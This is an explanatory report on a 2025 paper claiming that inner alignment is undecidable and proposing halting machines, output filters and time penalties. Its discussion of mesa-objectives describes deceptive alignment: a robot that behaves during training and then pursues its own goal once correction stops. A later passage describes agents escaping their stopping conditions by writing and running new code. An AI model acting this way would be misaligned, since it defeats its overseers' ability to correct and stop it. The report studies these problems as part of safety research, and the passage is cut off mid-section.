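# Is inner alignment undecidable, and would machines that always halt solve the problem?

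## What does the paper claim, and what does a reader need to know first?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their builders intend. Most researchers approach it experimentally, by training a model, testing it and looking for cases where it goes wrong. A smaller group uses computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer at all, to ask whether a general test for alignment could exist.

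*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) claims that no program can take an arbitrary AI system, read its code and correctly report whether all of its outputs will meet a given standard. It proposes that designers stop trying to certify arbitrary systems after the fact and instead build AI from a finite stock of parts and operations that they have already proved safe. The finished system should also always halt, meaning that it stops after a finite number of steps. The theorem behind the first claim is old and secure. The proposal needs more scrutiny, since a machine that always halts can still give a bad answer.

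Four computer scientists at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica in Brazil wrote the paper for a collection on AI alignment in the journal *Scientific Reports*. They posted a preprint in August 2024, and the journal published the article on 4 May 2025. The published version has a stronger title, in which halting machines "resolve" the problem; the preprint's title only mentioned undecidability and halting machines together. The authors also added a comparison with safeguards that developers instill by training, a discussion of AI agents, equations that penalize a system for running too long, and a passage on test-time training, in which a model keeps learning while in use.

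They claim less in the text than in the title. In their final remarks they write that the article "rephrases established theorems in the light of AI" and makes no empirical contribution. They also concede that guaranteed halting does not make a system aligned. It makes alignment decidable, which means roughly that a program could check it, and they write that this "is not a solution for the alignment problem". So "resolve" can mean at most that a question no program could answer becomes one that some program could.

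### Outer and inner alignment

The designers of a modern AI model specify its behavior indirectly. They choose an objective, such as a score to maximize, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the score is high. This can fail in two ways. In a failure of outer alignment, the objective does not capture what the designers want. For example, an agent rewarded for points in a game may find a way to collect them without ever finishing the game. In a failure of inner alignment, the objective is right but the trained model pursues something else.

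Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training is a kind of search, in which the algorithm tries parameter settings and keeps those that score well. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that this search might produce a model that itself searches through possible plans and chooses the ones that rate highly by some internal standard. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), its internal standard the mesa-objective, and the objective used in training the base objective. They defined the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the base objective and the designers' intentions, and the inner alignment problem as closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

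Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Later work often uses the term "inner alignment" more loosely. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) first presents it as the question of whether a system robustly fulfills its given objective, then gives a more formal version in terms of mesa-optimizers.

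Melo and colleagues discuss the worry about mesa-optimizers, in particular the possibility that a large model might follow the intended objective during training and switch to another one after deployment. But they formalize something simpler. By their definition, a system is inner aligned if every output it gives, on every possible input, meets the standard, regardless of how it works internally.

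An agent can be aligned under one definition and not the other. Suppose that in every maze the agent could meet, the doors are red and nothing else is. An agent that seeks red things then always ends up in the right place, so it is aligned by the output test even though its mesa-objective is wrong. An agent that aims for doors but sometimes gets lost has the right mesa-objective but fails the output test. A theorem about outputs therefore does not automatically apply to the question Hubinger and colleagues raised, which was about what a model is aiming at.

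### Turing machines and the halting problem

Proving that no program can do a certain thing requires an exact definition of a program. The usual choice is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has two states. In the first state the machine writes 0, moves right and enters the second. In the second it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first. On a blank tape it writes 010101 and so on forever.

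Turing machines are crude, but most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that anything computable can be computed by some Turing machine. AI models are programs, so the thesis covers them too. This includes a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, if the random numbers count as part of its input. A Turing machine has no limit on memory or running time, so if no Turing machine can do a task, a bigger or faster computer can't do it either.

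Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it. Code can therefore serve as data. One program can examine another, as a virus scanner does, and a program can even receive its own code as input.

A program halts if it finishes after a finite number of steps. For example, a program halts if it just prints "hello", but not if it repeats an instruction for as long as 1 equals 1. It is harder to tell whether a program halts if it goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is false. The code is only a few lines long, but working out whether it halts would settle the conjecture.

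The halting problem is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. No program can do it, and the proof is short. Suppose somebody had written a program H that takes the code of a program p and an input x, always finishes, and correctly answers "halts" or "does not halt". Then one could write a second program, D, which works as follows:

1. D receives the code of some program p.
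2. D runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own code.
3. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "does not halt", D stops.

When D is run on its own code, it loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "does not halt". H is wrong either way. Everything in D apart from H can be written, so H cannot exist. Melo and colleagues compare this to a librarian compiling a catalog that predicts whether each book will have a sequel, where one author reads the entry on their own book and does the opposite.

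Turing's 1936 paper dealt with a slightly different question, about machines that are supposed to print digits forever. The version above became popular later. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, described the result as folklore among programmers. He had never seen a proof in print, though Turing had told him one in a railway carriage in 1953.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single program always halts with the right answer. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, because a program can try every smaller divisor. Whether a program halts is undecidable. Each particular program still either halts or runs forever, and people can prove which for a great many of them. If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough. But no method can answer "no" for every program that runs forever without also giving that answer for some programs that halt.

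### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that nearly every question about what programs compute is undecidable, just as the halting problem is.

The theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. A program that doubles a number by adding it to itself and one that multiplies it by two compute the same function, so they share all their semantic properties. The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem*, a textbook chapter, gives examples of questions about a program's code and questions about its behavior. A program can check whether another program has more than 22 lines or contains a "while" statement by reading its code. But no program can determine in every case whether another program halts on input 0 or ever outputs an even number.

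By Rice's theorem, every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. More exactly, let φₙ be the function that program n computes, where all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function is undefined for any input on which the program never halts. Let C be any set of these functions. A program can decide, for every n, whether φₙ belongs to C in only two cases: when C is empty and when C contains all these functions. The proof shows how to turn a program that decided membership in any other C into one that solves the halting problem.

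Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, which are properties of the function a program computes. The LessWrong entry *Rice's Theorem* points out that one can easily tell whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. The theorem doesn't cover this property, because a slower program could compute the same function in more steps. The theorem also allows methods that check semantic properties for large classes of programs, as long as they can fail on some others.

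Melo and colleagues, a little loosely, list whether an AI ever reaches a certain internal state as an example of a semantic property. Two programs can give identical outputs while passing through different states, so this property is not semantic and Rice's theorem does not cover it. (The question is still undecidable for arbitrary programs, by a separate argument from the halting problem.) Rice's theorem does not cover mesa-objectives either, because they are also a matter of internal structure. It applies to alignment only once someone has defined alignment by outputs, which is the purpose of the judge function.

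### The judge function

Melo and colleagues assume that outer alignment has already been solved, meaning that the designers have written their values and preferences down as a program, the judge function J(i, o). It takes an input i and an output o, always halts, and returns 1 if o is an acceptable response to i and 0 if it is not. For a chatbot, i and o are texts. For a robot, i might be its sensor readings and o a command to its motors.

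This report uses a simple judge, J, as an example throughout. J rejects any reply that contains the word DELETE and accepts every other reply, whatever the input. If M is an AI model and M(i) is its reply to input i, then M is aligned with respect to J when J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every i, which means that M never gives a reply containing DELETE.

Melo and colleagues require the judge to reject at least one input-output pair and, for every input, to accept at least one output. The DELETE judge meets both conditions. It rejects the reply "DELETE all files" to the request "tidy my folder", and it accepts "OK" as a reply to any input.

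Together the conditions ensure that some programs pass and others fail, as Rice's theorem requires. The first condition guarantees that a program fails if it gives the rejected reply to the input in question. The second guarantees that some program passes. With the DELETE judge, that program can answer "OK" every time. With a more complicated judge, it can test each possible reply with J in order and give the first one J accepts. This search always ends because an acceptable reply always exists. The second condition also matters for the output filter, one of the safeguards that Melo and colleagues propose, because the filter needs an acceptable reply to replace each one the judge rejects.

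The example also shows how much Melo and colleagues assume away. The test passes a model that answers "I have erased your files" and fails one that warns "never type DELETE here". These are faults in the judge, so they are failures of outer alignment. Inner alignment, as Melo and colleagues use the term, is about whether the model satisfies the judge it has, good or bad. A model that avoided DELETE in a million trials but would use it in reply to one untested input is misaligned in this sense.

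A program can check a single reply against this judge just by searching the text for one word. A verifier, a program that reads M's code and reports whether M is aligned, would have to account for every possible input, and there are infinitely many.

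## Why can no program check every AI for alignment?

Melo and colleagues give two proofs that no verifier can exist. In the first, which they call informal, they build a program that does the opposite of whatever the verifier predicts. In the second, they use the verifier to solve the halting problem. Both are versions of standard proofs of Rice's theorem, and both need a small correction.

### A program that contradicts its verifier

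Suppose somebody has written a verifier V. It takes the code of any program and the code of the judge, always halts, and correctly answers "aligned" or "misaligned". With the DELETE judge, "aligned" means that the program never gives a reply containing DELETE. Now consider a program C that does the following with any message it receives:

1. C obtains a copy of its own code.
2. C runs V on that code and the judge's code.
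3. If V answers "aligned", C replies DELETE. If V answers "misaligned", C replies OK.

V's answer doesn't depend on the message, so C gives the same reply to every message. If V returns "aligned", C always replies DELETE, so it is misaligned. If V returns "misaligned", C always replies OK, so it is aligned. V is wrong about C either way. A programmer could write every part of C apart from V, so V cannot exist.

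Step 1 may look suspicious. In the proof about the halting problem, the program D received its own code as input, but C receives a user's message and has to find its code by itself. Melo and colleagues point out that on an ordinary computer a program can copy the part of memory that holds its instructions. There is also a way that doesn't depend on the hardware. It works like this instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

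Anyone who follows the instruction prints the instruction itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a programmer can build the same trick into any program, which can then use its own code instead of printing it. C passes its own code to V.

Melo and colleagues instead start from an existing AI model and build an adversary that behaves like it "for most of its inputs". If V answers "aligned", the adversary gives a rejected reply to at least one input, which is enough to make it misaligned. If V answers "misaligned", the adversary gives an accepted reply, but one accepted reply does not make a program aligned. Suppose the original model replies DELETE to the message "clear my inbox", and the adversary copies that reply. The adversary is then misaligned, so V was right and there is no contradiction.

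C avoids this problem because it replies OK to every message. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) likewise proves Rice's theorem with a program that behaves entirely like a known member of the class or entirely like a known non-member. The preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also mixed up the two verdicts at this point. The published article corrects that error but keeps the gap.

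### From the halting problem to alignment

The second proof is a reduction, which means that it shows how a solution to one problem would also solve another. Take any machine M, which need not be an AI, and any input w. To find out whether M halts on w, somebody writes a new program with M and w built in. It does the following with any message it receives:

1. It runs M on w, ignoring the message.
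2. If M halts, it replies OK.

It is enough to give the new program's code to V, without running it. If M halts on w, the new program replies OK to every message, so it is aligned. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches the second step, so it never replies. As long as V answers "misaligned" in that case, its answer shows whether M halts on w. This would work for every M and w, so V would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

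In the article, the new machine runs M on whatever input it receives, not on a fixed w. The machine might then reply to some messages and not to others, so we could not tell from a verdict on the whole machine whether M halts on w. Building a fixed w into the machine solves this, as in Gumbau Mezquita's (2026) proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

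The argument has a larger gap in the case where M never halts. The new machine then runs M forever and never replies. Melo and colleagues write that it computes a function "without property P", where P stands for alignment, but nothing in the construction ensures this. Whether the machine is misaligned depends on how the definition treats machines that never reply, and the article leaves this open.

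### Does a program that never replies count as aligned?

The judge J(i, o) cannot determine whether a program that never produces an output is aligned, because it needs an output to judge. Melo and colleagues at one point describe alignment as "never producing harmful output", and a silent program meets that description. But they also require the verifier to check that the judge accepts M(i) for every input i, and a silent program has no M(i) to accept. Whether a silent program should count as aligned probably depends on its use. A chatbot that hangs gives no harmful instructions, but a braking system that never responds is dangerous.

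Suppose first that an aligned program must reply to every message. A silent program is then misaligned, and the reduction works as it stands.

If silence is acceptable, the new program is aligned whether or not M halts on w, so V's answer doesn't show whether M halts. We can fix this by changing the program's reply from OK to DELETE. If M halts on w, the program now replies DELETE to every message and is misaligned. Otherwise it stays silent and is aligned, so V's answer again shows whether M halts.

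| Treatment of silence | Reply after M halts | If M halts on w | If M never halts on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | OK | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Acceptable | DELETE | Misaligned | Aligned |

General proofs of Rice's theorem explicitly address whether a program that never answers has the property in question. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that it doesn't, and swaps the roles of the two programs if it does. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) starts by running the supposed verifier on such a program to find out.

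So alignment is undecidable on both readings. C leads to the same conclusion without requiring a choice between them. V always halts, so C always replies.

The readings differ in how much an incomplete check can achieve. Here, a program can confirm a property if it eventually answers "yes" for everything that has the property and never for anything else, though it may run forever when the property is absent.

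If silence is acceptable, a program can confirm misalignment by finding one bad reply. It runs the model for one step on the first message, then two steps on each of the first two, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. It has to alternate between messages this way because the model may never answer the first one. It shows each reply to the judge as it appears. If the model ever replies DELETE to anything, this search will find it, though there is no general limit on how long that takes. No program can confirm alignment on this reading. If one could, running it alongside the search for bad replies would always produce an answer, and alignment would be decidable.

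If the model must reply to every message, no program can confirm in general that it is aligned, or that it is misaligned. A bad reply still proves misalignment, but a model is now also misaligned if it never answers some message, and no amount of waiting can show that an answer will never come. In the reduction, the version that replies OK is misaligned exactly when M never halts on w. A program that could confirm misalignment could therefore confirm that a machine runs forever. Anyone can already confirm that a machine halts by running it, so having both methods would solve the halting problem.

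No program can confirm alignment in every case, for a similar reason. Consider a program that receives a message and runs M on w for one step per character. It replies OK if M is still running and loops forever if M has halted. This program answers every message exactly when M never halts on w, so confirming its alignment would again confirm that M runs forever.

### Outputs and internal objectives

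Rice's theorem applies to inner alignment in Melo and colleagues' sense, because the judge evaluates only inputs and outputs. It does not apply to the question of which objective a system pursues internally, which Hubinger and colleagues raised, because two programs can behave identically but pursue different objectives. Suppose one program prints OK in reply to every message. A second program drafts many possible replies, rates each by how likely the user is to delete files after reading it, and selects the highest-rated one, but then discards it and prints OK. Both programs compute the same function, but only the second is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searches for replies that get files deleted.

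The internal question may still be hard to answer. Fox (2024) proves in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that a trait of machines can be undecidable without being semantic. One example is having an even number of lines and never replying DELETE. This trait isn't semantic because it depends partly on how the code looks. But a program that could decide it could also decide alignment, since anyone can add a blank line to a program with an odd number of lines without changing what it does.

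Whether a program can check every AI for an internal objective depends on what counts as having one. Suppose a program counts as pursuing an objective only if its search for good plans runs. Someone could insert "run M on w" just before the search, and checking for the objective would then require deciding whether M halts on w. If the definition only requires a particular piece of search code to appear somewhere in the program, a text search can check for it. Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective only in words, and their definition is not exact enough to determine which case applies.

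Hubinger and colleagues also define a "behavioral objective", the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by what it does. Rice's theorem can apply to questions about this objective because it depends only on behavior. But it is not their main interest. They write that arguably even a brick has a behavioral objective, and that a bottle cap's is just to behave like a bottle cap.

Defenders of the output test can reply that a hidden objective matters for safety only when it changes some output. Gumbau Mezquita treats alignment as semantic for this reason, because safety concerns what a system does. The reply also covers deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues find particularly worrying. In their example, developers want a robot to go to corner A of a small grid, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B. The robot runs five times, and the developers can modify it only after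 each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, they correct it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can then go to B three times. The robot looks aligned during training, but its last three runs end in the wrong corner, so a test covering every input it could ever receive, including those after training, would count it as misaligned.

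This reply is good as long as the system stays fixed, but weaker if developers keep training the model. Training changes the model's parameters, so two models with identical outputs today may differ after the same update. The program that searches for ways to get files deleted is harmless only because its last line discards the result, so anyone planning to edit it would want to know what the rest of it does.

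### All programs and particular programs

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but not a proof about a particular program. For example, the program that prints OK whatever the message can be one line long, and anyone who reads that line can prove that it never replies DELETE. Melo and colleagues mention such trivially safe programs and stress that their result is about arbitrary systems: "The keyword here is arbitrary." Fox gives the example of NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. No program can decide in every case whether another program solves a problem in NP, yet computer scientists have shown that many particular problems belong to it.

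The question about any single program is technically decidable, because either a checker that always answers "aligned" or one that always answers "misaligned" is right. Knowing which one is right can be very hard. For example, a program might respond to any message by searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and reply DELETE if it finds one. If silence is acceptable but DELETE is not, proving that this program is aligned means proving the conjecture.

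Melo and colleagues conclude that there are many AIs that "cannot be proven to be aligned or not", which is true relative to a given set of axioms. A computer can list every proof that follows from the axioms. If the axioms correctly settled whether every program is aligned, a verifier could search the list for a proof about the program in question, and alignment would be decidable. Because alignment is undecidable, any sound set of axioms leaves some programs unsettled. Stronger axioms may settle some of those, and the unsettled programs may look nothing like a useful AI system.

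Considering only neural networks does not necessarily avoid the theorem. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of it for the extensional, or semantic, properties of machines built from recurrent networks, which feed the results of earlier steps back into later ones. Like Turing's proof, this one ignores the memory limits of real computers. The result covers a whole class of machines, whereas a trained model with fixed parameters is one particular program. Rice's theorem does not settle whether that model's developers could prove that it never replies DELETE.

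## Would guaranteed halting make alignment checkable?

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking a restricted class of programs. Melo and colleagues begin with feed-forward neural networks, which pass an input through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies, adds and applies a simple function to the results. The amount of work is the same for every input, so the network always halts. If the input has L bits, a checker can determine whether the network is aligned by running it on all 2^L possible inputs and showing each output to the judge.

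Checking every input can take too long. At a million runs per second, a network with 20-bit inputs takes about one second to check. With 80-bit inputs, enough to store ten characters of text, the check takes about 38 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

Melo and colleagues suggest checking regions of inputs instead of single inputs as a shortcut. In many networks, each unit is either on, passing a number along unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once the checker fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find out whether any input with that pattern leads to a forbidden output. But n units can have up to 2^n patterns. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange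 and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the problem stays NP-complete when the network rounds its numbers to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does.

Verification software often does better than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a test on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The test checks whether small changes to the pixels of a given image can change the classifier's answer. It therefore covers only inputs close to that image, whereas alignment has to hold for all inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit for verification at a few million neurons.

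### A program that always halts and still can't be checked

Melo and colleagues also make a general claim. They write that making halting decidable for a class of systems makes other non-trivial properties decidable too, "especially their alignment". This is false without a further condition. Take any machine M, started on a blank tape, and consider a program that receives a number t and does the following:

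1. It runs M for t steps.
2. If M has halted by then, it replies DELETE. Otherwise it replies OK.

This program always halts because it runs M for only t steps. If M halts after 5,000 steps, the program outputs OK for every number below 5,000 and DELETE for the rest. If M never halts, it always outputs OK. So the program is aligned exactly when M never halts, and a verifier that worked for all programs that always halt would solve the halting problem.

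*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) uses the same construction to prove a stronger result. If a programming language requires the number of repetitions of every loop to be fixed before the loop starts, every program in it is guaranteed to halt. Even so, no method can decide for every such program whether it outputs zero on all inputs.

Guaranteed halting makes some questions easier. Running an always-halting program shows whether it replies OK to the number 5. This is a semantic property that some always-halting programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem fails for such programs. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, works out exactly which properties are decidable. They are built from conditions that fix the replies to finitely many inputs and conditions that limit, for each n, how complex the first n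 replies may be. Whether a program never replies DELETE is still undecidable.

Guaranteed halting also makes misalignment easier to confirm, because the machine replies to every message. A checker can try messages one by one until it finds a bad reply, but it still can't confirm that no bad reply exists.

Feed-forward networks are checkable because they always halt and have finitely many inputs. Any program that always halts can be checked exhaustively if the length of messages is limited. A single limit on steps, the same for every input, can have a similar effect. A program that stops within 1,000 steps reads at most 1,000 characters of a message, so if alignment depends only on its replies, it is enough to check its replies to messages up to that length. The program that runs M for t steps has no such limit, because its running time grows with t.

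The same issue arises for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and return one result after a fixed number of layers, so they always finish. If the arithmetic is exact and the text can have any length, no program can decide in every case whether some text triggers a given result. Limiting either the length of the text or the number of bits in each number makes the question decidable, but still very hard.

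### Finite computers

Real computers already have limits of this kind. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must have repeated a state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore wait for 2^m steps and conclude that a program still running will never halt. In principle, this makes halting and alignment decidable on any real computer, without special design. A halting guarantee can help in practice only by reducing the computation the check requires.

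Melo and colleagues anticipate this point and reply that checking a computer takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. This overstates the memory required, since the checker only needs room for a copy of the first computer's memory and a counter of about the same size. The real obstacle is time, because even one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

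They propose working within a limit such as 2^80 steps instead, with about 32 (2^5) terminal states, so that human specialists can examine each one. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would get through 2^80 steps in two weeks. That is feasible, but only if the 2^80 steps cover all inputs together. Limiting the length of each run doesn't limit this total. There are more than 2^80 possible 20-letter messages, so a chatbot that always answers within a second can still take far too long to check exhaustively.

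### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues propose building systems from models already proven aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment. Any system built this way in finitely many steps is itself aligned, and the list of steps serves as the proof, so nobody has to check the finished system.

This works well for halting, since running one always-halting program after another also halts. Whether combining models preserves alignment depends more on the operation. Suppose neither of two models ever uses the word DELETE, but one replies DEL to some message and the other replies ETE. Joining their replies produces DELETE. Joining them with a space between is safe, because DELETE contains no space, so it could only appear within one of the two replies.

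Feeding one aligned model's output into another can also produce a misaligned system. If the judge accepts any reply up to twice as long as the message, a model that doubles the length of its input is aligned. But two such models run in sequence produce a reply four times as long as the original message, which the judge rejects.

It is also unclear what should count as the parts of a neural network. A single layer outputs numbers that a judge of texts can't evaluate, so proving that every layer halts doesn't show whether the finished model gives acceptable replies. Melo and colleagues leave applying their approach to language models for future work.

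In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. In one cited experiment, organizations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that none of the experiments showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments therefore don't refute Melo and colleagues' method, which would require a proof about how the agents interact as well as about the agents themselves.

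### The output filter

An output filter runs a model and shows its output to the judge. If the judge accepts the output, the filter passes it on; otherwise, it returns a substitute that the judge accepts, such as "OK". The user always gets an accepted output, so the model and filter together are aligned, whatever the model does. Melo and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that should output a probability but sometimes gives a number above 1. Adding a final step that limits the output to the range from 0 to 1 solves the problem.

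The filter avoids the undecidable question because nobody has to find out whether the unfiltered model is aligned. With a filter, the program that runs M for t steps outputs OK for every number, whether or not M ever halts.

The filter needs a time limit for models that might never halt. If the model hasn't produced an answer after a set number of steps, the filter returns the substitute. With this limit, the method works for any program. It takes extra computing time, and the substitutes may be useless. For example, if a model outputs DELETE for every input, the filter replaces every output with OK.

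The filter's safety then depends on its judge. A filter with the DELETE judge, for example, lets through "I have erased your files". Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge, which is the outer alignment problem. The judge must also be a program that always halts, which limits what it can assess. If the model's outputs are programs, Rice's theorem implies that any judge that rejects every harmful one must also reject some harmless ones.

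Developers do use filters of this kind, but they train the judges on data, and such judges come without a guarantee. Ball, Gluch and colleagues show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering both prompts and outputs also faces serious computational limits.

### Loops

A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, with each pass through its network. A loop feeds the text back in until the model produces a token that marks the end. Every pass halts, but the model is not guaranteed to produce the end token. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports tests on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. All of them sometimes got stuck, meaning that they repeated the same sequence of 30 items at least 20 times. The tests had a limit of 30,000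 tokens, so even these runs ended.

An AI agent runs a language model inside an outer loop. It calls the model, carries out an action such as running a command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the model's output marks the task as done. Even with a token limit on every call, the agent may run forever. A judge that checks each reply separately may also miss harm that builds up over several replies, as when an agent writes DEL to a file and then adds ETE.

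The simplest remedy is a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps. If an agent can make at most 50 calls of at most 30,000 tokens each, it makes at most 1.5 million passes through the network. The actions between calls need time limits too.

Melo and colleagues also suggest putting the limit inside the system, as a hidden parameter θ that changes with each step and eventually forces the model into a terminal state. θ could be a simple counter that overrides the model's output, or it could be some of the model's weights, which the system would alter as it runs. A counter is easy to verify, but if θ consists of learned weights, someone has to prove that the model reaches a terminal state for every input.

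A system can reach a terminal state in this sense without stopping. The terminal state can be a small set of states that the system cycles through forever, as when a reasoning model endlessly adds the word "Wait" to its output. It can also be unsafe. For example, a pump could settle permanently into the state "keep pumping". Specialists would therefore have to examine the terminal states.

Melo and colleagues also suggest using test-time training, in which some layers of a network keep adjusting their own parameters while the model is in use, and designing the adjustments so that they always converge to a trivial solution after enough steps. They don't give an update rule with a proof that it does this, and making the adjustments steadily smaller isn't enough. If the first adjustment has size 1 and each later one is half as large as the one before, the parameters converge but never move more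 than 2 from where they started, and the trivial solution may be further away. Parameters can also approach a limit forever without reaching it, so the system still needs a rule for when to stop.

### How the time limit affects the cost of checking

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows how much depends on the limit. It studies networks with at most four units per layer. Such a network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four more, which become its next input. A checker receives a region of starting points and a target region, and must determine whether any starting point leads to the target. If the target consists of bad states, this is a safety question.

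The difficulty arises because such a network can imitate any Turing machine. Bournez and colleagues store the tape as the base-4 digits of a number, writing 1 for each 0 on the tape and 3 for each 1. The tape 01 becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 7/16. One of the four numbers holds the tape to the left of the head, and another holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. A third is working space. The fourth becomes and stays positive if the simulation reads a digit that doesn't belong to a valid tape. Repeated passes through the network carry out the machine's steps.

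The cost of checking depends on the limit on repetitions and on how the problem states it:

- If the limit is in tally marks, the number of repetitions can't exceed the length of the problem's description. Checking is then NP-complete.
- If the limit is in ordinary binary digits, a short description can allow an enormous number of repetitions. Checking is then NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that confirming a proposed proof of a "yes" answer may take exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that no method for NEXP-complete problems is fast in every case.
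- If there is no limit, checking is undecidable, even for a single starting point.

This supports Melo and colleagues' view that a limit on running time makes a question decidable. But the problem stays in NP only if the limit is small, and even then it is hard. The results describe the worst case for networks that use exact arithmetic, and Bournez and colleagues caution that these results don't explain how verification software performs on trained networks. They also believe the two harder cases would disappear for networks that can't increase the distance between two points, because the construction in their proof has to multiply numbers by 4 to read the tape.

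### Rewarding a system for stopping

Melo and colleagues also propose building the time limit into the system's objective, with the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t).

R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with operating time t. After some time T, the cost must exceed the reward for every state. The paper illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and can't make it stop.

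Suppose each trip with a bucket earns 10 points until the cauldron is full at 100 points, and the penalty after t trips is e^(0.1t), one of the exponential forms they recommend.

| Trips t | Reward R | Cost C | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 97.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 7.4 | 92.6 |
| 47 | 100 | 109.9 | −9.9 |

Utility U is highest after ten trips, when the cauldron is full, so a broom that maximizes U stops then. From the 47th trip on, the penalty for making trips outweighs the value of any state.

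Melo and colleagues state two conditions, that the cost keeps rising and that it eventually exceeds every reward, but these don't quite guarantee halting. Suppose the reward after t steps is 100 − 2/t and the cost is 101 − 1/t. The cost always rises and is always higher than any possible reward. But U is −1 − 1/t, which also rises, from −2 to −1.5 and on toward −1, so a perfect maximizer would never stop. The exponential cost avoids this problem because it grows without limit while the reward has a maximum.

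Even with a suitable time penalty, the system halts only if it maximizes U. Developers can train a model on U, but the model may learn to pursue something else. This is the inner alignment problem as Hubinger and colleagues define it. For example, a broom trained with a working water gauge might learn to carry water whenever the gauge reads below full. In training it would stop after ten trips, as U requires. If the gauge later broke and always read half full, the broom would never stop, however large the penalty. Melo and colleagues mention the case in which a system can no longer measure the water level, and they expect the time penalty to guarantee halting there.

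They also describe a utility function that modifies itself each time the system calls it, so the penalty rises without a separate clock. This depends on the same assumption, since the system must keep consulting the function and acting on the result.

An external counter that cuts the broom's power after 12 trips works whatever the broom is trying to do, as long as the counter is out of the broom's reach. Melo and colleagues note that agents able to write and run their own code may escape the conditions meant to stop them, so the counter should run on something the agent can't change and also cover any new programs the agent starts.

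## How does the paper compare with similar arguments, and how was it received?

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from the theorems that Melo and colleagues use. Some conclude that nobody can control advanced AI, and others that developers should prove each system safe before running it. They disagree mostly about what an advanced AI must be able to do and whether it is acceptable for a safety check to reject some safe systems.

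### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no control strategy could reliably stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, from doing harm. They divide the task into two problems. The harming problem is to decide whether running a program R on an input D will harm humans, where D may be as complex as the state of the world. The control problem is to block the run if it would do harm and allow it otherwise.

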